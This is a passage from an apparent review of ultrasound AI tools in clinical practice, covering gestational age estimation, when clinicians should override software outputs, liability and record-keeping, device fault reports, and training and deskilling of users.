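An output of "no clot" is harder to check because it covers only the stretch of vein that the user recorded. Reviewing the clip, however carefully, would not reveal a clot a few centimetres lower. A patient with a newly swollen calf after surgery therefore still needs a formal scan of the leg, even if the software output is "no clot" and the vein at the groin looks normal to the clinician.

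### A pregnancy dated from sweeps

The Butterfly Gestational Age Tool, which the FDA cleared in March 2026, works from sweeps that the user doesn't interpret, so it leaves the user almost nothing to review. The user first measures the fundal height (the distance from the pubic bone to the top of the womb), which determines how many sweeps the software needs. Afterwards, the user can add notes or easily delete the result, but nothing on the screen indicates when to delete it.

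Experts would also have trouble estimating gestational age by eye. In the experiment on explanations, sonographers who dated pregnancies by looking at clear images of fetal heads were off by more than three weeks on average. Asking a midwife to confirm the software's estimate by looking at the sweeps would therefore not protect against errors.

The FDA's summary reports a test on 111 women. For each method, the table shows the range, in days, that should contain about 95% of the differences from dates based on the woman's last period. The iQ+ and iQ3 are Butterfly probes.

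| Stage of pregnancy | Software with iQ+ | Software with iQ3 | Sonographer's fetal measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 21 weeks | −7 to +12 | −11 to +10 | −7 to +11 |
| 22 to 27 weeks | −8 to +13 | −9 to +10 | −7 to +13 |
| 28 to 37 weeks | −18 to +19 | −20 to +14 | −17 to +20 |

The software did about as well as a sonographer. Part of the spread in every column comes from the last period, since women may misremember it or ovulate early or late. But the estimates are rough late in pregnancy, and the test's criterion for acceptable error from 28 weeks onward was 30 days either way. In these later weeks, estimates made with the iQ3 probe differed from the sonographers' measurements by an average of about five days in one direction, compared with about one day for the iQ+ probe.

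The test provides little evidence about use by novices in remote clinics, because seven physicians and six sonographers did the scanning, and 94 of the 111 women were scanned at Butterfly's own offices.

### Where no trained reader exists

The argument for such a tool is that many women have no access to a sonographer. Butterfly Network (2026) points out that nearly half of rural US counties lack hospital obstetric services, and that 92% of maternal and newborn deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries. The company has deployed the tool in Malawi and Uganda. Jeffrey Stringer, whose university team developed the underlying model, told the UNC School of Medicine that the goal was "to decouple image acquisition from interpretation".

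In clinics where nobody can read an ultrasound scan, the alternative to the model's estimate of gestational age is often one based on the woman's uncertain memory of her last period and a tape measurement of her abdomen. Requiring every user to be able to read the scan would keep the tool out of the clinics that need it most. The development study cited by the FDA also suggests that little accuracy is lost without a trained reader. The model's average error was 3.9 days, compared with 4.7 for standard fetal measurements, and the results were similar in Zambia and North Carolina.

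This argument depends on knowing the tool's error rate when its intended users operate it. *Use of artificial intelligence for gestational age estimation*, a meta-analysis, found a pooled error of only 2.55 days for models that analyse sweeps. But according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings*, only one of the meta-analysis's 17 studies came from a low- or middle-income country. Researchers have begun to fill this gap. *A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment* tested a similar system on sweeps by novices with eight hours of training. *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system* is a protocol for comparing midwives using another company's software with sonographers, in 969 women at 13 health facilities in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa.

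The FDA also cleared the tool for narrower uses than the company promotes. Butterfly Network lists "faster decisions in emergency settings when gestational age is unknown" among the intended benefits. In an emergency, a clinician usually wants the gestational age for prenatal management or delivery planning, and the FDA excluded both uses. Under the FDA's indication, the estimate is adjunctive, meaning that it adds to other information, and the tool covers only a single fetus inside the womb, at a presumed 16 to 37 weeks. A user who doesn't interpret the images can't confirm from the sweeps that there is only one fetus.

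A clinician can check the estimate against other evidence. Suppose a woman with contractions comes to a rural clinic. She is 35 weeks pregnant according to the date of her last period, but the software estimates 31 weeks. This 28-day gap is larger than nearly all the differences in the FDA test, so ordinary error is unlikely to explain it. She may have the date wrong, the fetus may be unusually small, or the sweeps may have been poor.

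The midwife should ask the woman how sure she is of the date and whether she had an earlier scan. The fundal height helps too, because in the second half of pregnancy its value in centimetres roughly matches the number of weeks. A height of 34 cm would support the woman's date, although twins or extra fluid can also enlarge the womb. Repeating the sweeps may reveal a scanning mistake, but a second estimate of 31 weeks would be weak confirmation because it comes from the same software. If the software and the woman's date still disagree, the midwife should refer her to a hospital that can examine the fetus and care for a premature baby, which is safe whichever date is right. Changing the due date to fit the software could hide a fetus that has stopped growing.

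### The arithmetic of disagreement

When a clinician and the software disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the clinician is right in 30 of 100 disagreements. Overriding the software every time gives 30 correct answers, and accepting its answer every time gives 70. Overriding at random half the time gives about 50, because it replaces more right answers than wrong ones. A clinician who overrides on a vague feeling of doubt will do no better than chance overriding if the feeling is as common when the software is right as when it is wrong.

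To be right in more than 70 of the 100 disagreements, the clinician has to identify the ones where the software is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the question is whether the ejection fraction is below 40%, and the software's tracing visibly leaves the ventricular wall in 25 of the disagreements. Suppose also that the clinician is right in 20 of those 25 and in 10 of the other 75.

| Rule | Correct answers in 100 disagreements |
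|---|---|
| Always override | 30 |
| Override half at random | 50 |
| Always accept | 70 |
| Override only if the tracing is visibly misplaced | 85 |

The last rule gets 20 right by overriding and 65 by accepting. In general, the score is

correct = 70 + c − s,

where, among the cases the clinician overrides, c is the number in which the clinician is right and s the number in which the software is right. Overriding a group of cases therefore helps only if the clinician is right in more than half of them. A misplaced tracing, a foreshortened view or a "B-line" that doesn't start at the pleura could each mark such a group. The pregnancy tool shows no comparable faults on its screen, so the reasons for rejecting its estimate have to come from elsewhere.

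This rule treats both kinds of error as equally harmful, which is wrong for a leg clot. Suppose the software reports no clot in 100 patients, but the clinician suspects one in each of them and is again right in 30. Accepting the output would send 30 people home with a clot that could travel to the lungs. Sending all 100 for a formal scan would result in 70 unnecessary scans. If missing a clot is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary scan, the scan is worthwhile whenever the chance of a clot is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. The clinician should doubt the software here even though it is usually right, but should order a better test before recording a clot.

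### Five cardiologists who rejected right answers

A visible reason for doubt can also mislead people. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) asked five US cardiologists to read 200 stored echocardiograms with and without software designed to detect severe narrowing of the aortic valve. The software uses measurements already in the record and doesn't analyse images. It flagged all 100 patients who had severe narrowing according to an expert panel, 18 of the 50 with moderate narrowing and none of the 50 with mild or no narrowing.

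The cardiologists detected 79.4% of the severe cases without the software and 83.8% with it, a difference that chance could explain. The software had flagged every severe case, so each time they missed one while using it, they did not accept a correct finding. Their reading time fell by about a quarter with the software.

Most of the misses were in patients with a low pressure gradient. A severely narrowed valve usually causes a large drop in pressure, but the drop can be small if little blood is flowing through the valve. In this set of cases, a low gradient was a poor reason to reject the flag. The software flagged 53 severe cases with low gradients, and the 18 moderate cases it flagged presumably had low gradients too. Overriding every flag with a low gradient would have corrected those 18 but dismissed the 53 severe cases.

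Playford and colleagues suggest that long-established reporting habits kept the cardiologists from changing their minds. They had not used the software before, so distrust would have been reasonable at first. Some of the researchers are affiliated with Echo IQ, the software's maker, and they chose a set with many more difficult severe cases than a clinic would see, so a higher proportion of flags would be false in ordinary practice. Even so, when an output conflicts with one familiar sign, the clinician should check other measurements, such as the valve area, before rejecting the output. The software did help the cardiologists get better at deciding whom to refer for further tests, which is often the right response to conflicting signs.

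### Who answers for the result

Elnaeem reports that no framework transfers any share of accountability for an imaging report to software, and that legal analyses consistently place it with the operator and the supervising clinician. Which of them signs the report depends on the country. In the United States, the interpreting physician signs the final report and the sonographer is responsible for image quality. In the United Kingdom, some sonographers issue reports on their own authority. A bedside physician usually both acquires and interprets the images, and so bears the responsibility alone.

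Companies describe their products in line with this arrangement. UltraSight, for example, reserves the final interpretation for a qualified physician. This wording assigns responsibility but doesn't ensure that the responsible person can check the findings. A physician who reviews a nurse's clips the next morning can reject a bad view but can't move the probe to get a better one. The pregnancy tool is described as "adjunctive", which means it should be used alongside other evidence for dating the pregnancy, and a user in an emergency may not have any.

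The European Union's AI Act comes closer to listing what review requires. It treats most AI in medical devices as high-risk, as Elnaeem notes. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article guarantees clinicians enough time for review, and clinicians who are aware of automation bias can still be influenced by it.

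An amending law has postponed these duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, including medical devices.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, provided that a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so ultrasound AI needs the FDA's permission even if its reasoning is easy to check. The FDA can also permit a tool whose reasoning the user has no way to check, as it did with the pregnancy tool.

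There is little evidence about how courts will treat a clinician who follows or rejects an output. Clinicians seem to face more pressure to accept a false alarm than to question a negative output, judging by the Penn State mock jurors and the two Munich radiologists who felt legally compelled to follow up doubtful flags. But the jurors read about an invented case, and two radiologists are too few to generalize from. Clinicians who reject a flag can probably best protect themselves by recording their reason at the time.

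### What to write down

A final report alone doesn't show how the clinician and the software reached the result. Someone reviewing the case later also needs the clinician's first judgement, the clip the software analysed, the automated finding as it appeared, the software version, the probe, the final decision, and the reason for any override. For the breathless man, the entry might read: "By eye, before output: reduced. Automated ejection fraction 54%, app version 7.3. Tracing departs from the side wall during contraction. Rejected. New clip: 41%. Formal echocardiogram requested."

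The first judgement shows whether the software changed the clinician's mind. The version matters because updates can change how the software measures, and Elnaeem advises departments to recheck its measurements after an update. A department that notes the probe could discover a difference like the one between Butterfly's two models.

Clinicians are more likely to skip the reason for an override than any other part of the record, especially if accepting a finding takes one tap and rejecting it opens a form. A short list of reasons would be enough, such as "wrong view", "tracing misplaced", "conflicts with examination" and "looks wrong to me". The software should save the original value when someone edits it, because overwriting it destroys the evidence of the disagreement.

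A department can use these records to estimate how often clinicians are right when they disagree with the software. Suppose 40 disagreements were later checked with a formal echocardiogram, and the clinician was right in 12 of them, or 30%. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45%, so accepting the software would still be the better default. If the clinician was right in 3 out of only 10, the range would be about 11% to 60%, which is too wide to support any rule. The department can then look at each reason for overriding separately, and may find that clinicians are usually right when they cite a misplaced tracing but not when they write "looks wrong to me".

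Clinicians tend to order formal scans for the patients who worry them most, so the checked cases in a department's records may not be typical. Mistakes that the clinician and the software both make can go unnoticed, because there is no disagreement to investigate. A department should therefore also send a small random sample of the agreed findings for expert review.

### Reporting a suspected fault

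Local records cover one department, but a fault in the software may affect every hospital that uses it. In the United States, hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and clinicians can voluntarily report suspected malfunctions to the FDA.

The Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) found at least 1,401 reports to the FDA from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the agency's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The reports are unconfirmed, and several may describe the same incident. The FDA warns that they often lack detail and can't establish blame on their own. Nobody knows how many times clinicians used the devices during those years, so the count can't give a failure rate.

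One report concerned Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound images and comes from the same maker as the fetal program discussed earlier. It alleged that the software "wrongly labels fetal structures and associates them with the wrong body parts". It did not say that any patient was harmed. Samsung Medison, which owns the product, told Reuters that the report does not indicate a safety issue and that the FDA had not requested any action. Without the images, a clinician cannot tell from either account how often the software mislabels fetal structures.

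The most serious allegations involve a surgical device, not ultrasound. The TruDi Navigation System shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are. After its maker added AI, the FDA received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, compared with eight before. The increase may reflect wider use or more willingness to report. At least ten people were reportedly injured, and two patients who had strokes have sued, though Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, says there is no credible evidence linking the AI to any injury.

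The cause of a fault can be hard to find. According to at least 16 reports, AI-assisted heart monitors made by Medtronic failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. The company reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to data display problems and told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some incidents. This is the manufacturer's own account, but a confusing display can mislead a clinician as much as a wrong calculation can, and it is also worth reporting.

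A useful bedside report contains the same details as a good override record: the clip, the software's output and version, the probe, and the result of a later test. If the software labels a fetal kidney as a stomach, the clinician should save the image before correcting the label, tell colleagues who use the same device, and stop relying on that label until someone finds the cause.

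## Training clinicians and keeping their skill

A clinician must be able to recognise a kidney on ultrasound to report that the software has labelled it as a stomach. Most ways of checking and overriding the software depend on this kind of skill, which someone who learned to scan with the software switched on may not have.

### Three abilities

A clinician who uses ultrasound AI needs to be able to capture the image, read it without help, and judge when the software is likely to be wrong. Being good at one of these doesn't make a person good at the others.

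Getting the image is largely a manual skill of making small changes in angle and pressure while watching the screen. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis* points out that if the user never captures the right view, neither an expert nor an algorithm can recover what is missing. But people can record usable clips that they can't read, as the unaided non-experts in the Vietnamese intensive-care study did with merged B-lines.

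Expert readers can still misjudge the software. The five cardiologists who rejected correct flags for severe aortic stenosis could read an echocardiogram, but they had no experience of how often that program was right. Clinicians learn this by comparing a product's outputs with the true answers. They also need to be able to read the images themselves, because a warning that the software fails on foreshortened views doesn't help someone who can't recognise a foreshortened view.

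### Two weeks with a handheld scanner

In a randomised trial by Baum and colleagues, 43 internal-medicine residents with little ultrasound experience carried a handheld scanner for two weeks. Twenty-two had a scanner with software that labelled the heart's structures, guided the user to the apical four-chamber view and estimated the ejection fraction. The other 21 had a different device without these features. Nobody gave either group feedback on their scans.

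Everyone then scanned the same practice patient with the plainer device. *Methods for teaching postgraduate point-of-care ultrasonography*, a systematic review, notes that the residents who had practised with AI therefore took the test without it. Their median image-quality score was 4.5, compared with 2 in the other group, and they found the view faster. In a quiz using video clips, 85% of them recognised reduced heart function in this view, compared with 50% of the others. The difference in overall quiz scores could have been due to chance, so the trial is better evidence about acquiring images than about interpreting them.

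Extra practice may explain some of the AI group's better result. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice* (Lenning, Garrison and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 5.5 practice attempts in the AI group, compared with 2 in the other group. The guidance may have helped residents learn more from each scan or made them more willing to scan, and a department would welcome either effect. In another trial in the systematic review, lending out a handheld device for unsupervised practice did not make people scan more often or improve their skill. In the Lenning trial, five of the 22 residents in the AI group missed the final scanning test, compared with one of the other 21, so the result would overstate the benefit of AI if those five were the weaker scanners.

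The two groups felt about equally confident, although one scanned much better. Both groups' trust in the AI features stayed low to moderate. The trial did not test whether the residents could tell wrong outputs from right ones, and a general distrust of the software would not help them do that.

### Guidance that helped residents but not novices

Lenning and colleagues had 14 novices and 10 experienced users each record the apical four-chamber view on three practice patients, both with and without AI guidance, in random order. The novices were mostly first-year emergency medicine residents and received 20 minutes of teaching. The experienced users were second- and third-year residents. Reviewers rated the clips without knowing which ones were guided.

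| | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experienced without AI | Experienced with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All essential structures visible | 59% | 57% | 67% | 87% |
| Correct slice through the heart | 17% | 26% | 37% | 60% |
| Probe correctly placed | 39% | 43% | 73% | 73% |
| Median time | 75 s | 136 s | 66 s | 98 s |

Guidance nearly doubled the novices' scanning time without clearly improving their images. Lenning and colleagues suspect that these users lacked the hand skills to benefit. An instruction to tilt the probe helps only someone who can tilt it without sliding it across the chest. Lenning and colleagues suggest at least an hour's introduction to the device and the scan.

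Among the experienced users, only the improvement in getting the correct slice was statistically significant. The same ten people got it in 18 of 30 recordings with guidance and 11 of 30 without. The novices also improved on this measure, by about 9 percentage points, and the experienced users' larger gain could be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't establish that guidance works better for experienced people, but it does show that a beginner may not become competent just by switching it on. Even with guidance, the experienced users got the wrong slice in four out of ten recordings, and an ejection fraction measured from such a slice could be misleading.

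AI guidance may help skilled users. *Real-time guidance by deep learning of experienced operators* found that sonographers with more than five years' experience recorded more correctly aligned views when they used a scan assistant. But in *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant* (2026), Lenning's team found no immediate benefit when trainees scanned the right upper abdomen, where trauma doctors look for blood around the liver.

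### More favourable teaching trials

*AI-enhanced guidance demonstrated improvement in novices’ Apical-4-chamber and Apical-5-chamber views* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 medical students and interns at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. All of them had an instructor, and 21 also had AI guidance. The guided group scored 88% on the two apical views, compared with 76% for the others, but took almost a minute longer over the whole examination. Overall scores were not significantly different, at 67% with guidance and 64% without. The guidance stayed on during the test, so the better apical views show what students can do with the software, but not what they had learned from it.

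In *Effectiveness of traditional, artificial intelligence-assisted, and virtual reality training modalities*, Lau, Acharyya and colleagues (2025) gave 66 medical students in Singapore an hour of practice with an instructor, an AI-guided handheld scanner or a virtual-reality simulator. The students then recorded five views of a volunteer's heart on an ordinary machine without AI guidance, and did so again three months later without further training. The last two columns show how many students recorded images good enough to assess both ventricles, fluid around the heart and the patient's fluid status.

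| Taught by | Quality score out of 25 | Score after 3 months | Usable images | Usable after 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | 15.8 | 14.9 | 82% | 36% |
| AI guidance | 13.4 | 13.2 | 50% | 19% |
| Simulator | 13.2 | 13.5 | 73% | 14% |

Lau and colleagues conclude that AI guidance was "non-inferior" to an instructor, meaning that it was not worse by more than 5 points, a margin they had chosen in advance. The AI group still scored 2.4 points lower, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain, and half of its students could not record a usable set of images. An hour alone with the software is useful where there is no teacher, but on these results a department with a teacher shouldn't replace them with it.

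AI may also help people learn to read images if they see its result after making their own judgement. Alpert, Kwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Point-of-Care Ultrasound*, describe a randomised trial by Dadon and colleagues in which emergency department clinicians judged the ejection fraction on recorded clips. One group saw the software's result after each answer and the other didn't. On 40 new clips, the feedback group got better at telling normal from abnormal hearts, while the control group got worse. Both groups got worse at recognising severely reduced function, but the feedback group declined less. The trial didn't test whether any benefit lasted.

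This arrangement preserves the feedback that builds skill, which Kumar and Blaivas say learners lose when software simply does the interpretation. But learners may also adopt the software's mistakes. If a program overestimates heart function in borderline cases, people who correct themselves against it will learn to do the same, so some of the teaching clips should have answers from a formal echocardiogram.

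A small trial in radiology, rather than at the bedside, also supports using software to teach. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* reports that residents learning to grade breast ultrasound scored 52 on average after computer-assisted training, 54 after teaching by an expert and 38 after studying alone. The three groups included only 12 residents in total.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

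Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability in people who rely on automation. For example, a physician who once judged heart function well by eye may no longer be able to after two years of reading the software's estimate off the screen. A resident who has had that estimate since the first week of training may never have learned to do this. Retesting would reveal the physician's decline, but the resident's score might never fall because it was low from the start. Finding the resident's gap requires a comparison with people who trained without the software. A resident who never learned the skill needs to be taught it, whereas practice may be enough for the physician.

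Elnaeem found no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers. Sánchez searched across medicine and found only one study that measured deskilling directly, in colonoscopy. Any conclusion about ultrasound from that study is an extrapolation.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had started using software to find polyps. They counted adenomas only in colonoscopies done without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 2 to 10.

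Sánchez calls this an early signal. The study was observational and covered a short period in one country. Detection might have fallen anyway because of a trend, the season or a different mix of patients, although a fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or just searched less carefully when the software was off, or whether the change lasted.

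Ultrasound skills fade even when clinicians don't use AI, which makes a before-and-after comparison even harder to interpret. *Is ultrasound training sustainable?*, a review of 31 studies of bedside ultrasound training, found that every kind of competence it examined declined over 1 to 12 months. Image acquisition declined most, by a median of about 12%. Among the students in Singapore taught by an instructor without AI, the share who could record usable images fell from 82% to 36% in three months. If those students had been using AI in the meantime, a simple before-and-after study might have made it look responsible for the whole decline.

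Many bedside users are probably more at risk of never acquiring the skill than of losing it. The Polish endoscopists were experienced before they used the software, but manufacturers sell ultrasound guidance largely to inexperienced users. According to *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, practising alone is also risky because errors in handling the probe can become habits that persist despite later teaching. Guidance that corrects probe handling during the scan might prevent some of these habits.

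### Training people to catch errors

General education about AI may not be enough to protect clinicians from its errors. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases with a language model available. The researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians, and this group reasoned less accurately than the other half. The course may still have reduced the harm, but the trial couldn't measure this because it had no untrained group.

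A more specific approach is to let clinicians practise on scans that the software got wrong. They would see the clip and the software's output, decide whether to accept that output, and then learn the true answer. This feedback is probably essential. Participants in the heart-sound experiment received none, and few remarked that the AI had got worse. This training is still a proposal for ultrasound users, and the literacy trial is a reason to test it before relying on it.

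The practice set should also include correct outputs, and the score should count how many of them the trainee rejects. Suppose the software answers a yes/no question wrongly on 15 of 100 scans, and a trainee spots 60% of the wrong outputs but also rejects 10% of the correct ones. The trainee corrects 9 errors and introduces 8 or 9 new ones. If the software is wrong on only 5 scans, the same trainee corrects 3 errors and introduces 9 or 10. The more accurate the software is, the fewer correct outputs a clinician can reject before introducing more errors than they correct. Trainees should therefore learn to respond to a vague doubt by recording another clip, and to reject an output only when they can identify a specific fault.

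Elnaeem says that clinicians also need to know each product's weaknesses, such as Caption Guidance's difficulty with the inferior vena cava. A department can teach these in a few minutes with saved clips of the product's typical failures. The teaching trials described above did not test this recommendation.

Departments that keep override records could also use them to show each clinician which of their reasons for rejecting an output usually prove right. Sánchez suggests monitoring how often clinicians and software disagree, and regularly testing how well clinicians perform without the software. He says both proposals still need testing in practice.

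Testing whether clinicians have become less accurate without AI takes many scans. A clinician whose accuracy has fallen from 85% to 75% would get about 15 scans right out of 20 instead of 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If ten clinicians had the same decline, their combined score would be about 150 out of 200 instead of 170, which is much stronger evidence. A small department can use these tests to look for a general loss of skill, but one round includes too few scans to judge an individual.

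Clinicians can get some of this practice during everyday scanning. If they state their own reading before the AI's output appears, they practise interpreting images every time. To practise finding the view, they also need to turn off the acquisition guidance now and then. They should do this with stable patients, and switch the guidance back on if they can't get an adequate image.

### What users ask for and what professional bodies require

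In 2025, Wong and colleagues published COMPASS-AI, a survey of 1,154 health professionals worldwide about AI in bedside ultrasound. The largest share (27%) named training and education as the single greatest barrier, compared with 18% who named clinical validation. More than half said they lacked enough training to use the tools effectively, and 83% considered the lack of standardised training or credentialing a significant barrier. About 74% agreed that they would need to verify every AI finding with their own interpretation before making a decision, which requires being able to read the scan.

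In the survey, 86% of clinicians with one to five years' experience thought AI would increase their confidence, compared with 53% of those with more than ten. This is a concern if confidence rises faster than skill. But the answers are mainly expectations, since 77% of respondents had never used an AI tool in patient care. Most respondents worked in intensive care and used ultrasound frequently, so the survey provides little evidence of what a nurse new to handheld ultrasound would need.

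Professional bodies still expect clinicians to be competent without AI. The American Institute of Ultrasound in Medicine's *Training Guidelines for Physicians Who Perform and/or Interpret Diagnostic Ultrasound Examinations* (2023, revised 2025) require physicians to demonstrate competence in both performing and interpreting scans in their area of practice. The Australasian Sonographers Association states in *Artificial Intelligence and Sonography* (2025) that AI can't replace sonographers' expertise and independent judgement. In *Point-of-care ultrasound in primary care* (2026), European ultrasound societies set out an agreed core curriculum of basic examinations for family doctors, which each country can adapt.

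Some newer guidance also covers how to use AI. *AI ultrasound needs responsible clinical stewardship*, a summary of an editorial in a journal of the world ultrasound federation, says training must preserve clinicians' competence without AI while adding AI literacy. In *AI Research Webinar* (Schnittke, Bellinger and colleagues, 2026), emergency physicians on an expert panel warn that federal clearance doesn't guarantee that a tool is suitable for clinical or educational use.

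### Must every user be competent without the software?

There is a strong case for requiring clinicians to be able to read scans without AI, wherever they can learn to. Someone who can't read a scan can't check the software's findings, and is left without an interpretation when the software gives no result, as often happened in the Glasgow study. Baum's trial suggests that beginners may also judge their own ability poorly, so a department can't rely on them to know when they need help.

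One objection to this rule is that it would deny scans to patients who live far from any expert. *AI-Enhanced POCUS in Emergency Care* notes that basic competence requires many supervised examinations, which can be a significant barrier where resources are limited. Ong, an investigator in a trial of AI-guided scanning by novices, told Healio (2025) that the software could bring heart scans to rural practices and patients' homes. Ong added that the trial took place at two large teaching hospitals and that other settings needed further study.

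Alpert and colleagues describe a study by Tromp and colleagues in which seven nurses scanned 94 patients during home visits, after a day's training and another session a month later. Software analysed the images afterwards and assessed the ejection fraction acceptably, although image quality limited what it could analyse. Alpert and colleagues think the study supports the feasibility of screening more strongly than it supports AI's ability to diagnose heart failure by itself.

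Whether an untrained reader should use the software depends largely on what happens after a negative result. Suppose nurses scan 1,000 patients with suspected heart failure, 60 of whom have weak hearts. If the software were as accurate as it was in Glasgow and gave a result for everyone, it would flag 37 of those 60 patients and 47 of the other 940. Referring all 84 for a full scan could find 37 patients who might otherwise have waited much longer for a diagnosis. But the other 23 patients with weak hearts would have a negative result. If the clinic treated that as an all-clear, those patients could be worse off than if nobody had scanned them.

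A clinic without an expert can reasonably use the software to decide whom to refer sooner. It should not use a negative result to cancel a referral or stop a treatment that the patient's symptoms justify, unless a study with similar users and patients has shown that the software rarely misses the disease. Nurses who use the software still need enough training to recognise a failed scan and to know which patients the product doesn't cover. A remote reader can check doubtful clips, and whoever runs the service can compare a sample of results with formal scans.

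Hospitals with trained readers have much less reason to make this exception. They can teach residents to scan and read without AI, and test them before allowing them to act alone on the software's findings. Residents can practice with AI guidance before that test, provided that someone regularly switches it off and checks what they can do without it.
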